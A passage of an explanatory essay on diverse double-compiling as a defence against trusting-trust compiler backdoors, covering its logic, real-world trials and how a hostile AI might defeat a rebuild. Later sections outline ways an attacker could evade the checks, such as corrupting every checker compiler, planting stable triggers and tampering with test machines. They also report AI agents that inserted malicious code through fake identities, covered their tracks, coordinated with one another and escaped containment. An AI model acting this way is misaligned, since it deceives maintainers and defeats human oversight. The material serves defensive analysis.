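Conclusion: corresponds(P, s_P)
```

Thus a clean grandparent compiler ensures one of the conditions for a match. If there was no grandparent, perhaps because somebody translated s_P into machine code by hand, other evidence must support premise 7.

The machine checking leaves little doubt that the conclusions follow from the premises, but it cannot show that the premises are true of a particular compiler on a particular occasion. Wheeler used a third program, mace4, to confirm that each set of premises is consistent, which does not prove that they are true.

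### What a match shows

By the first theorem, a match shows that A corresponds to s_A, provided that T translated s_P accurately, s_P describes a sound compiler, and nobody interfered with the procedure. A corrupted A can therefore produce a match only if one of these conditions fails. The usual worry is that T contains an attack with the same effect as the one in A. An accidental bug in T is very unlikely to reproduce a self-copying backdoor exactly.

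Wheeler says that passing the test with an unproven T is more like a legal proof than a mathematical one. Its strength depends on how likely it is that T has the same attack. Suppose, for illustration, that people initially give A a 50 per cent chance of being corrupted, and that a clean A always produces a match. If a corrupted A would have a 1 per cent chance of meeting a T with the same attack, the chance that A is corrupted falls to about 1 per cent after a match:

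0.5 × 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.01

If the chance of a shared attack is 50 per cent, the same match lowers the probability of corruption only to 33 per cent. The rebuilders therefore need to estimate how far the AI's access extended before they can judge how strongly a match counts as evidence against corruption.

A match also applies only to the file the tester examined. Someone could distribute a different executable under the same name. Testers can guard against this by publishing cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) of both the executable and the source.

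### What a mismatch shows

A mismatch means that at least one premise of the second theorem is false, but it doesn't identify which one. Someone may have tampered with A, or P may have been corrupted when it compiled A. T may have mistranslated s_P, the compiler may not be deterministic, or the tester may have used the wrong settings. Schneier therefore overstates the result when he writes that the compiler under test is infected if the final files differ.

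By the first theorem, a match implies that the executable corresponds to its source, but an executable that corresponds perfectly can still fail the test. Somebody may have added unused data to the end of the file, added instructions that do nothing, or built it with an equally sound compiler other than the one in the records.

The test can also give a mismatch if A is clean and T is corrupted in a way that affects s_P. Rebuilders who then blamed A, discarded it and adopted stage2 would be replacing a clean compiler with a corrupted one.

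The regeneration check can rule out many innocent causes in advance. Repeating the test with other trusted compilers helps narrow down the remaining causes, because stage2 should be the same whichever sound compiler the tester starts from. If several unrelated compilers lead to the same stage2 and it differs from A, the fault is probably in A or in the records of how it was built. If just one of them leads to a different stage2, the fault is more likely in that compiler. The tester can also examine the differing bytes, which sometimes reveal what the additional code does.

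### Malicious code in the source

DDC cannot find malicious code that is written into the source. If s_A contains a backdoor, an uncompromised compiler translates it along with everything else, and stage2 matches A. In 2016 programmers discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was inserting calls to a data-collection function into the programs it compiled, with little documentation. Wheeler cites this as something DDC would typically not detect.

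People have to find such code by reading the source, which may be hard if someone has disguised it. In 2003 an unknown attacker tried to add two lines to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The lines looked like a routine check that compares two values, which in C takes a double equals sign. They used a single equals sign instead, which changes a value. The project's change-tracking tools flagged a discrepancy, and the developers soon recognised it as an attack.

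The parent's source matters as well. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which the malicious code appears in the source of only some versions. Suppose an attacker adds a self-copying backdoor to the source of version 2 of a compiler and removes it from the source of version 3. If the developers build version 3 with version 2, the backdoor will be in version 3's executable even though it is absent from the source.

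A tester who uses version 2's source as s_P will get a match, because stage1 then contains the backdoor too. Premise 2 is false in this case, but only someone who reads version 2's source will discover that. If version 3 has since recompiled itself, the tester can use version 3's source as both s_P and s_A, and the backdoor will cause a mismatch. Wheeler advises running DDC on every release before anyone compiles with it or, if that is impractical, at unpredictable intervals.

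### Whether the method "fully" counters the attack

Wheeler says in the dissertation's title that DDC "fully" counters the attack. He chose the word partly to distinguish the title from that of the earlier paper, because the dissertation covers all compilers and the paper covered only self-parented ones. He also defends the word on the grounds that the problem Thompson exposed was the lack of a practical way to verify independently that an executable corresponds to its source, and DDC provides one.

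The main objection is that the tester still has to trust something. Thompson had concluded that nobody can trust code they did not totally create themselves. In *Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC) counters "trusting trust"* (2013), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, the commenter paulj argued that DDC's assumptions still require you to write or verify everything yourself or else trust someone, as Thompson had said. In LWN's *Compiling Rust with GCC* (2022), another reader proposed writing a small assembler by hand and building up from it to a trusted compiler for use in DDC. Paulj replied that building your own toolchain is Thompson's advice, not DDC.

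Wheeler replied in the LWN discussion that he and his critic disagreed about what the problem was. He saw the problem as having to trust one thing totally without being able to verify it. People still have to trust something, but the risk is much smaller if they can check it independently in several ways.

Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, answered a similar objection from Jeremiah Orians, who advocates building compilers up from very small seeds. Orians said that DDC works only with a trusted compiler, or with two compilers that do not share a compromise, and that it contributes nothing without proof of either condition. Wheeler replied that the dissertation gives advice on finding such compilers and that the different methods support one another.

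The critics are right about the logic. Premise 1 says that T translates s_P accurately, and the test assumes this without proving it. Running the test again with another compiler provides more evidence, but each run needs a similar premise about the compiler it uses. "Fully" would be wrong if it meant that nobody had to trust anything.

But this assumption is far weaker than the one people make without the test. Anyone who uses a compiler has to trust everything it does, whereas the tester needs T to get only one compilation right. As Schneier points out, people also don't have to know in advance which of the two compilers to trust. Both can be malicious, provided they are malicious in different ways. *Open Source Software connection* (sourcejedi, 2009), a reader's comment on the dissertation, drew the same conclusion but stressed that the two compilers must be independent.

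Wheeler's strongest argument is that, to escape detection, the attacker must corrupt the compiler under test and every compiler that anyone uses to check it. The corruptions in the checking compilers can differ, but each must lead to exactly the same stage2, since a one-bit difference produces a mismatch. The attacker usually cannot know which compilers the testers will use, because the testers can choose them after the attack or write a new one and keep it secret. The defender needs only one uncorrupted checking compiler to detect the attack, whereas in most of computer security the defender has to protect everything and the attacker needs only one way in.

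This advantage disappears if the attacker has already compromised every compiler the defender could choose. Andrew Prock, a reader of Schneier's post, pointed out in 2006 that the victim of such a sophisticated attack may have a hard time finding a compiler without the same backdoor. People recovering from a hostile AI would face the most severe form of this problem.

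## What happened when the test was tried on real compilers

Clean compilers have often failed DDC at first for reasons unrelated to a backdoor, and finding the reason was the hardest part of the best-documented trials.

Nobody had publicly tried the test before 2005. Wheeler quotes two messages sent to GCC's mailing list in 2004. One writer knew of no attempt, and the other guessed that everybody hoped someone else was making one.

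### A small C compiler

Wheeler first tried the test on tcc, the Tiny C Compiler, which Fabrice Bellard had expanded from his entry in a contest for obscure C programs. Tcc was small and fast, and its licence let anyone repeat the experiment. It could also compile the Linux kernel while a computer was starting up, which suggested that it had few defects.

To make a compiler to test, Wheeler built tcc 0.9.20 with GCC 3.4.3 on a PC running the Linux distribution Fedora Core 3, then worked up through 0.9.21 to 0.9.22, having each release compile itself. He then imagined a user who had only the final executable and its source code and wanted to know whether they matched. To find out, he ran DDC with GCC 3.4.3 as the trusted compiler. Because both the original build and the DDC check started with GCC, the trial could only show whether the procedure worked on a real compiler, and could not have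 revealed an attack that GCC had inserted into tcc.

Wheeler had to remove some inconsistent optimisation settings from the source of tcc 0.9.20, a tiny compiler, before GCC could compile it. Because tcc comes with a library of routines that it copies into the programs it builds, each stage of the test took two compilations instead of one. The library's archive file recorded the time of compilation, so he compared the compiled code before it went into the archive.

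The regeneration check succeeded, but DDC gave a mismatch. After much effort, Wheeler traced it to two faults in tcc.

The first fault affected small numbers. The processor can store a constant between −128 and 127 in one byte instead of four. To find out whether a constant v is small enough, tcc uses a test that amounts to this:

```c
if (v == (int8_t)v)   /* is v unchanged when cut down to one byte? */
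```

The number −36 is `ffffffdc` in hexadecimal when stored in four bytes, and `dc` when cut to one. C requires the program to expand that byte back to four bytes before comparing it with v. Because the byte represents a negative number, the expansion restores the `ff`s, so the two sides are equal and tcc can use the short form. But tcc 0.9.22 left out the expansion when compiling this kind of expression. A copy of tcc built by tcc therefore compared `ffffffdc` with `000000dc`, found them unequal and used the long form.

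GCC compiles the expression correctly, so a tcc built by GCC wrote three-byte instructions where a tcc built by tcc wrote six-byte instructions with the same effect. The grandparent compiler had mistranslated the parent's source, and the third theorem requires an accurate translation.

The second fault involved a type of high-precision number that tcc stores in 12 bytes, although the value fills only 10. tcc's source code never set the other two. For the constant 0.0, a tcc built by GCC wrote eleven zero bytes followed by the byte `c9`, while a tcc built by tcc wrote twelve zero bytes. Programs ignore these two bytes, but any difference in them makes a bit-for-bit comparison fail.

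Wheeler patched both places in the source and repeated the two routes. The hashes of the compiler and its library then matched. To cover the unpatched release, he treated it as a successor to the patched one, checked that undoing the patches added nothing malicious, and recompiled until the output stopped changing.

The fault with small numbers was already in tcc's list of known defects, but Wheeler found the entry only after he had traced the cause himself. The regeneration check had missed both faults because a tcc built by tcc behaves the same way in every generation. A compiler can therefore pass that check and still fail DDC because of an ordinary bug.

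### A compiler known to be corrupted

The tcc trial did not involve an attack. For his dissertation, Wheeler used two small Lisp compilers by Wolfgang Goerigk, one sound and one with a self-copying backdoor. Goerigk had written them in a theorem prover's language. Wheeler adapted them to Common Lisp, a much more widely available dialect, and used GNU Clisp, an implementation of that dialect, as the trusted compiler.

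Both compilers correctly translated a program that calculates factorials. Both also reproduced themselves from the sound compiler's source, so both passed the regeneration check and the compiler bootstrap test. Their outputs differed only when Wheeler gave them a program called login.

DDC distinguished the two compilers, since stage2 matched the sound compiler's executable but not the corrupted one. Wheeler then listed the differences between stage2 and the corrupted executable. The extra code in the corrupted executable compared its input with the login program and inserted something when it found a match. Wheeler remarks that no compiler should check specifically for the login program.

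He could read the differences quickly because the compilers were small and produced instructions for a simulated machine as Lisp text. The same comparison on a large compiler for a real processor would list altered bytes, many of them harmless, because inserting a few instructions changes the addresses of everything after them. The trial confirms that DDC detects a self-copying backdoor, but people who did not already know what the backdoor did might need much longer to recognise it.

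### GCC

Aaron Hatcher, a colleague of Wheeler's, repeatedly tried and failed to apply DDC to the GCC executables that came with Fedora. The Fedora project had not recorded everything needed to recreate those files exactly, and some of the builds had depended on software that was not part of the distribution. Jakub Jelinek of Red Hat later tried to supply the missing information but could not. Nobody had needed it before, because many organisations store finished executables instead of regenerating them.

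Wheeler therefore built a new GCC executable from the public source code, recorded how he did it, and tested that executable. He used version 11.0 of icc, Intel's C compiler, as the trusted compiler. He thought it unlikely that GCC and icc contained the same attack, because separate organisations produced them and Intel could not legally have copied much of GCC's code into a proprietary product. But he mainly wanted to know whether DDC would work on a large compiler, and icc did not have to be trustworthy for that.

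The choice of compilers also determined which version of GCC Wheeler could test. The newer versions 3.4.4, 4.0.4 and 4.1.2 produced errors when he compiled them with icc, and the GCC included with his Fedora 9 system could not compile GCC 3.1.1. He settled on GCC 3.0.4, which both compilers could compile. A recovery team would have to test the compiler it actually needed, and might have to modify a second compiler until it could compile that compiler's source. Wheeler recommends that compiler developers regularly check that other compilers can build their source.

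Some obstacles were small. The build embedded the full path of the working directory, `/home/dwheeler/thesis/work`, in the finished executable, so repeating the build in another directory would have produced a different file. The build also called the `tail` utility with an old syntax that newer versions treat as a request to open a file, so Wheeler had to set an option to restore the old behaviour.

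DDC still gave a mismatch. Finding the cause meant working backwards through the compiled code of a very large program, which Wheeler calls extremely time-consuming. The mismatch came from libiberty, a library of basic routines that becomes part of GCC. According to GCC's documentation, each stage of a full build recompiles everything, including this library. But the build program skips any file that looks up to date. Because the compiled library was newer than its source, the build program copied the old version into the next stage instead of rebuilding it.

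The finished compiler therefore combined the output of two different compilers. The part from libiberty still came from whichever compiler had started the process, Fedora's GCC on one route and icc on the other, so the files could not match. If the starting compiler had put a backdoor into libiberty, the backdoor would have survived the supposed rebuild without copying itself, a security consequence that Wheeler does not discuss.

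The GCC documentation mentioned that fixing the build's handling of libiberty had long been on the to-do list, but Wheeler recognized this as a hint only later. He changed the build instructions to force a complete rebuild and repeated both routes, and this time every file matched.

The result shows that DDC can work on a large compiler in everyday use, but Wheeler tested only GCC's C compiler, leaving out the assembler, linker, standard library and operating system. He used the same ones on both routes, so an attack in any of them could have affected both results equally. He expected that including them would only take more effort. Including them matters because a corrupted utility, such as the one in the NixOS experiment by Malka and colleagues, can infect programs written in different languages.

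### Three starting compilers for Go

In a 2018 thesis at the University of Oslo, Skrimstad used DDC on the Go compiler with three starting compilers instead of one. One was a copy of Go 1.11beta1, a test release, that he had infected with a self-copying attack. The others were the stable release, Go 1.10.3, and GCC 8.1.0, which has a separate implementation of Go. He used each one to build Go 1.11beta1 from clean source. The normal Go build already compiles the compiler in several stages, so he didn't have to set up the two stages of DDC himself.

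The compilers descended from Go 1.10.3 and GCC were identical, but the one descended from the infected compiler was different, which revealed the source of the attack. Skrimstad points out that this reasoning works only if people have similar confidence in all the starting compilers. If two of the three carried the same attack, the clean compiler would look suspicious instead.

He too had to deal with innocent differences first. The Go compiler came out differently unless he built it in the same directory every time. He also had to delete two folders that the compiler worked without. One held temporary files that changed with every build, and the other held files from the first stage, which depended on the starting compiler. Deleting the files is safer than leaving them out of the comparison, since nobody can later run a file that the test did not cover.

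Skrimstad compared newly built compilers with one another, not with the executable that the Go developers had published. He also did not check whether builds on different computers would match. The Go developers have since made their toolchain reproducible. *Byte for Byte reproducibility across cross compilation hosts* (Shuralyov, 2025) reports that they have promised reproducible builds since version 1.21 and stop a release if the builds are not identical. Reproducibility removes much of the preparatory work for DDC but does not replace DDC, because builds that share a backdoor can still be identical.

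### Mes, OCaml and Java

Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) describes how the developers of GNU Mes, a small C compiler used as an early step in rebuilding a complete system from source, applied the test to their own compiler. At a meeting in Marrakesh, developers from three Linux distributions, Guix, Nix and Debian, each compiled Mes with a different major version of GCC. They then used the resulting compilers to build Mes again and got three identical files. Later work starting from tcc produced the same file. The developers called these early steps and planned to repeat the test with Clang and Microsoft's C compiler.

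Wheeler considers this the first publicly acknowledged use of DDC on an executable outside his own trials. It is still the only real-world application he discusses on his web page, which he has updated into 2026. But he thinks it raises confidence only to a limited extent. The first three results all came from GCC, and the distributions also shared the Linux kernel and the main C library, though the versions of each differed. He calls the details of the tcc result sketchy.

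Some languages have no second compiler to test with. Courant, Lepiller and Scherer tackled this problem for OCaml in *Debootstrapping without archeology*. OCaml's compiler comes with an executable of itself, which people need to build it. For their project, Camlboot, they wrote an OCaml interpreter in a small subset of the language and a compiler for that subset in Scheme, so they didn't have to write a complete second compiler. The interpreter can run the official OCaml compiler from source, very slowly, and have it compile itself.

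They used this route to test OCaml 4.07.1. Once built through the interpreter, the official compiler recompiled its own source, and the result was identical to the executable that came with OCaml. The official compiler ran about 27,500 times slower than normal in the interpreter, but the whole process took less than four hours, compared with under two minutes for an ordinary build.

Writing the final version of Camlboot took about two person-months, not counting earlier designs. The work was manageable partly because type checking doesn't affect how OCaml programs run, so the interpreter could leave it out, and it is a large part of a normal compiler. Courant and colleagues conclude that they have proved the absence of a trusting-trust attack in OCaml 4.07. As with any match, this result depends on assumptions about the checking tools, which here include the Scheme implementation and the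 C compiler that built OCaml's virtual machine.

Compilers for other languages vary in how easy they are to test. When Courant and colleagues wrote, an independent Rust compiler written in C++ could build version 1.39 of the official compiler, released in 2019. Getting from there to version 1.56 meant building each release with the one before it, which they estimated would take one or two days. Nobody had yet managed to build the main Haskell compiler without an existing copy of it.

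In *DDC4j*, Nyberg and Lundell of KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm looked for a second Java compiler. The existing alternative, ECJ, did not work for this purpose, and they decided that writing their own would be too complex. They used a sequence of Guix build steps that starts with C++ and ends with javac, the standard Java compiler.

In their thesis, Nyberg and Lundell first confirmed that their version of DDC detected an attack they had planted. They then tested Temurin 21.0.5, a widely distributed release of the Java development tools, and found it not very likely to contain a trusting-trust attack. In the notes with their code, Lundell and Nyberg (2024) write that Java has no truly trusted compiler, so the result supports the hypothesis that Temurin is clean but does not prove it.

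Two other KTH theses are about making the test easier to apply. In a 2023 thesis whose abstract Wheeler reproduces, Niklas Rosencrantz built a trusting-trust attack designed to steal Bitcoin and a DDC defence against it. Christensen's *Diverse Double-Compiling in a CI/CD environment* describes a program that automates the test for tcc. The program compiles tcc with each of two compilers, either of which might be malicious, then uses each resulting tcc to compile tcc again. It compares both final results with a copy built in the ordinary way.

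Christensen's code, chains-project's *ddc4cd* (2025), runs on GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically. The separate chains-project's *tcc-hardened* (2025) distributes the releases. Automation makes it practical to test every new version, as Wheeler advises, but someone still has to investigate when the files do not match. People recovering from a hostile AI also might not have access to an online service.

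*A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (Huberdeau, 2026) proposes starting DDC from the Unix command shell.

### Why clean builds differ

Skrimstad lists several common reasons why two honest builds of the same program differ. The tcc and GCC trials revealed others, and Wheeler mentions a report that some early versions of javac produced different output depending on where data was stored in memory.

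| Cause | How it changes the file | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | the build copies the current time into the file | remove the time or fix it at an agreed value |
| Working directory | the file contains the path of the folder where the build ran | always build in the same folder |
| Regional settings | dates and alphabetical order differ between countries | use the same settings everywhere |
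| Order of input files | the system lists the files in no fixed order | sort them first |
| Parallel compilation | tasks finish in a different order each time | run one task at a time, which is slower |
| Random names | the compiler invents labels at random | set and record the starting number |
| Uninitialised data | leftover bytes from memory end up in the output | correct the source |
| Incomplete rebuild | old compiled files remain in the new program | force everything to rebuild |

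Programmers can easily introduce such differences by accident. A June 2026 post, *I hate compilers*, gives the example of a short C++ program that uses the standard names `__DATE__` and `__TIME__`. The compiler replaces them with the date and time of compilation, so building the program a second later produces a different file.

The share of reproducible packages gives some idea of how common the problem is across a whole operating system. By July 2018, according to Skrimstad, the Debian project could reproduce 94.0 per cent of the source packages in Debian 9. The figure for openSUSE's Tumbleweed distribution was 94.7 per cent that June. Both projects were still working on the rest at the time, and the figures are now eight years old. Skrimstad stresses that a package that can't be reproduced isn't necessarily malicious.

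Even at those rates, a team rebuilding 1,000 packages would have had to explain 50 or 60 mismatches. The number could have been higher, because the Debian figure assumes that people follow the packaging instructions and use the buildinfo file from the original build, which records details such as the tool versions and the build directory. Without that file, even a reproducible package may not match.

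A first mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that a team gives a compiler a 50 per cent chance of being corrupted, that a corrupted compiler always produces a mismatch, and that a clean one does so 80 per cent of the time on the first attempt. The mismatch then raises the chance of corruption only to 56 per cent:

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56

If the team has already eliminated most of the innocent causes, so that only 5 per cent of clean compilers fail, the same mismatch raises the chance of a backdoor to 95 per cent. A mismatch's value as evidence therefore depends mostly on preparation, which is much easier before an emergency than during one.

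People who have explained away dozens of harmless mismatches may also assume that the next one is harmless. A team short of time might be tempted to accept files that differ only in places that look unimportant. Wheeler warns that it is extremely difficult to show that a difference has no effect when an adversary may have put it there.

Wheeler prefers to change the source or the build until the files match exactly, and then to review the changes, as he did with tcc. Recompiling several more times sometimes helps too, because the output may stop changing. Better tools have appeared since his trials, including diffoscope, which shows where two files differ and presents the contents in readable form where it can. He says he wishes he had had it.

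### Working without the original records

A recovery team might open an archive and find records missing, as they were for Fedora. To run the test, the team needs the old compiler and its source code, along with the exact versions of the tools, the options, the environment settings, the directory path and any local changes to the source. Few people would think to save the directory path, but in the GCC trial a different path would have been enough to cause a mismatch.

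These records need to be accurate, but they do not have to come from a trusted source. By the first theorem, a match is good evidence however A was made. If an attacker has falsified the records, the test will probably fail, which wastes time but does not make a corrupted compiler look clean. The exception is a record that lists malicious source code or settings, so people still have to read the code and settings listed.

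A team without the records can build a new compiler instead of testing the old executable, as Skrimstad did. The team compiles the same source through several unrelated starting compilers and compares the results. Because it makes every build itself, it can control and record the settings. Matching results would show that the new compiler was free of any attack that the starting compilers did not all share. They would not show whether the archived executable was clean, but the team would no longer need it.

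## What a hostile AI could add to the attack

Several old compilers can mislead a recovery team only if they all carry the same attack, which takes a great deal of work to arrange. Human attackers have not come close to doing this so far. A capable AI might get further, because some of the obstacles Wheeler relies on exist only because attackers have limited skilled labour.

### What human attackers have done

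The closest known relative of Thompson's attack is Win32.Induc, a virus that antivirus companies found in August 2009. It spread through Delphi, a commercial programming system for Windows. When an infected program ran on a computer with one of several older versions of Delphi, the virus added its code to the source of a standard library, compiled the library and left the result where Delphi would use it. Every program the developer built after that carried the virus, even though the developer's source code was clean. Induc did nothing except spread, and it circulated for months before anyone noticed. It also infected some password-stealing malware, because criminals had written it in Delphi.

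Induc reproduced through a toolchain, but it did not modify the compiler or search for a compiler's source code. It spread to another programmer's computer only when somebody ran an infected program there. A programmer could remove it by reinstalling Delphi from a clean disk and running no infected programs.

In 2015 attackers put altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tools, on Chinese file-sharing sites. Developers used them because downloads from Apple were slow. The altered copies, known as XcodeGhost, added a malicious component to every app they built, including a version of the messaging service WeChat, and the apps passed Apple's review. According to emails that emerged in a 2021 lawsuit, 128 million people had downloaded affected apps. The apps could not infect other copies of Xcode, so only developers who had downloaded an altered copy built infected apps.

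SUNSPOT, the implant that attackers used against the software company SolarWinds in 2020, ran on the company's build server and waited for builds of Orion, a network management product. When a build began, it replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original after the compiler finished. It altered neither the compiler nor the stored source code. Before the swap, it checked that the original exactly matched the expected version, since a mismatched replacement might have broken the build and drawn attention. Up to 18,000 customers installed the backdoored software.

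The backdoor in xz, a set of compression tools for Linux, came in through the source code. Somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for about two years and became a maintainer, while other accounts pressed the original maintainer to share control. In early 2024 Jia Tan published releases with malicious code hidden in what looked like test files. The instructions that extracted the code during a build were in the release archives but not in the public repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor that March because logins to a test machine were taking half a second too long.

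Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, spread through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. It searched developers' machines for login tokens and used them to publish infected versions of other packages those developers maintained. It infected about 500 packages, and a new version that November infected hundreds more. Like Induc, it copied itself automatically, but it spread using stolen credentials instead of a compiler.

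| Attack | What the attacker altered | Did it reproduce through a toolchain? | A check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win32.Induc | a compiled library in Delphi | yes | rebuild the program with a clean copy of Delphi |
| XcodeGhost | files inside Xcode | no | compare the copy of Xcode with Apple's |
| SUNSPOT | one source file, during the build | no | rebuild from the stored source on another machine |
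| xz | the source in the release archives | no | compare the release with the repository |
| Shai-Hulud | published packages | no | read the changes in each new package |

None of these attacks reinserted a backdoor into a compiler when somebody rebuilt it from clean source. This is weak evidence that nobody has carried out such an attack, since a successful one would be missing from the table. It is better evidence that the attack takes more effort than attackers have needed to make. The people behind the xz backdoor spent two years on one project and still saw no need to corrupt a compiler.

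### Corrupting every possible checker

Wheeler thinks one of an attacker's best options against DDC is to corrupt the trusted compiler, T, with exactly the same triggers and payloads as the compiler under test, which makes premise 1 false.

The attacker doesn't know which compilers the testers will examine or which they will use as checkers. Each corrupted compiler therefore has to recognise its own source, so the backdoor survives, and the source of every other compiler, so it can deceive a test. Five compilers make 25 combinations of compiler and source. If testers might use any of ten releases of each, there are 50 programs and 2,500 combinations. A slightly different effect in just one combination exposes the attack if testers happen to choose it.

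Corrupting one compiler takes little work. Thompson did it in 99 lines, and students in Oslo and Stockholm have built working attacks for their theses. The thousandth combination probably needs no new idea, only more careful work of the same kind, but by then a human team would run out of time and start making mistakes like Thompson's extra byte. An AI running many copies of itself could do much more of this work. It could also run DDC on the combinations in advance and correct the ones that failed. This is an inference from how well AI systems now write and test software, not the result of an experiment on compilers.

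The attacker also has to get into the organisations that build and distribute the compilers, and there is direct evidence that AI could help with this. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's test on a simulated company network with strong security controls. Earlier test networks had contained a weak path, but this one had none. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network without human help in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April.

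*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest reported run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, attempts on fifty such networks would cost about $8,400, less than most companies would pay for one professional security test. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

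The test leaves out some of what would make a real attack difficult. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. The models also only had to break in once. An attacker who corrupts a compiler has to leave a backdoor that stays hidden for months or years while the developers keep working, and Zero Energy did not measure whether the models could do that.

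Results on real products are less one-sided. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests in which models looked for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with between 14 and 17 per cent at each level for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, elite. A well-defended compiler developer might therefore still have kept out an AI at this level, and the attacker has to get past all the developers.

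Some of the obstacles Wheeler describes would remain no matter how many copies of an AI worked on the attack, or for how long. An AI cannot prepare a trigger for a compiler that nobody has written yet, and it cannot alter a disk that has been locked in a cupboard since before the AI existed.

### Triggers that never go out of date

Human attackers have to keep updating their triggers as the source code changes. An AI with continuing access could read each new version of a compiler and adjust the triggers the day it appeared. But each time it accessed the system, someone might notice the intrusion.

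Much of this obstacle disappears in a recovery without any effort by the AI, because people who rebuild from an archive compile source code that hasn't changed since it was archived. If the AI saw the same source before it corrupted the compilers, it could write triggers for those exact files, and the triggers would still work decades later. The SolarWinds attackers had a similar advantage because they knew exactly which version of the file to wait for.

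The rebuilders can bring the obstacle back by rewriting parts of the source before compiling it, which should defeat triggers that look for particular wording. A more elaborate trigger might recognise a compiler by what its code does, and so still work after variables are renamed or functions rearranged. It would have to analyse programs, which takes much more code than comparing lines of text, and Thompson's simple backdoor already made his compiler a fifth larger. Extra code would be less conspicuous in modern compilers, which are thousands of times the size of Thompson's, but DDC with a sound checker would reveal it at any size. How well an AI could write such a trigger is unknown.

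### Malicious source that passes review

DDC cannot detect malicious code in the source, so an attacker may do better to put it there. In a pop-up attack, the malicious code appears in only some releases. Wheeler expects this from an attacker who can get into the source repository but cannot alter executables, perhaps because a separate, well-controlled process builds them. Reviewers who read only the first and last versions will find nothing wrong. They have to read every change in between, and a large compiler receives thousands a year.

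For people, the slow part is getting somebody to accept the malicious change. Jia Tan took about two years to get into a position to do that. In July 2026 an AI agent tried a similar approach within a few days, although nobody had asked it to. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which the institute gave several models a security challenge and internet access. An agent based on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

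The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious had opened it in an isolated environment. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The incident shows that a current model can attempt the social side of a source-code attack without being told to. The agent was trying to complete the challenge it had been set, so the incident does not show that it wanted lasting control over anyone's software. AISI had disabled the filters that normally block misuse, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Only 10 of the 122 runs involved unsanctioned actions, and AISI could not tell how far the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

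Later results don't settle whether newer models are more inclined to do this. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. These findings can both be true, since a model may break fewer rules overall but still carry out more supply-chain attacks. AISI's result matters more for compilers because it is specific to supply-chain attacks.

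Malicious source also has to look innocent to the people who read it. Wheeler calls such code "maliciously misleading" and cites the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write harmful programs that appear correct. He thinks simple measures would expose many of the published examples. Reviewers can reformat the source automatically, which removes tricks that depend on indentation or on text that merely looks like a comment. They can also use languages and tools that rule out common mistakes, and train themselves to spot the rest. He also suggests developing secret detection tools, so that attackers cannot test their code against them.

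These measures target tricks that people have already thought of. The secret tools would lose much of their value if the AI had been on the machines where reviewers kept them. Even without access to those tools, an AI could write many detection tools of its own and revise its code until none of them flagged it.

Wheeler has a better argument for self-copying backdoors. A programmer can accidentally type one equals sign instead of two, but nobody accidentally writes code that recognises a compiler and inserts itself. A reviewer who finds such code will not mistake it for a slip, whoever wrote it. The argument does not cover ordinary flaws, because an AI could leave a believable mistake in the source of a network program, and a clean toolchain would compile it into every rebuilt system.

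Reviewers also need to see the same source that the compiler will read. A corrupted operating system could show them a clean version of a file and give the compiler a different one. Wheeler proposes viewing or printing the source on a separate trusted system.

### Tampering while people rebuild

Premises 4 and 5 are that the tester compiled the parent's source with T and then compiled the compiler's source with the result. An attacker who controls the test machine can make them false. In Wheeler's extreme example, the attacker lets the test finish and then replaces stage2 with a copy of the compiler under test, so the comparison is bound to succeed.

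A corrupted operating system could similarly give the tester a clean file to examine while running a different one. Wheeler suggests shutting the machine down and extracting the file directly from its storage, or widening the test to cover the operating system. He advises running DDC on machines with no connection to outside networks and only the software the test needs, ideally after rebuilding them from trustworthy media.

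SUNSPOT was a tool of this kind, but its makers had studied one build of one product. To interfere with a recovery, a human team would have to anticipate every procedure people might use, or watch them and respond. A surviving AI could watch many rebuilding sites at once and react differently at each. Some evidence suggests that separate copies would help one another. In the July incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them.

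Whether a surviving AI could interfere depends largely on how well people isolate the machines, and isolation failed several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the company's response after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026), the model had found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses.

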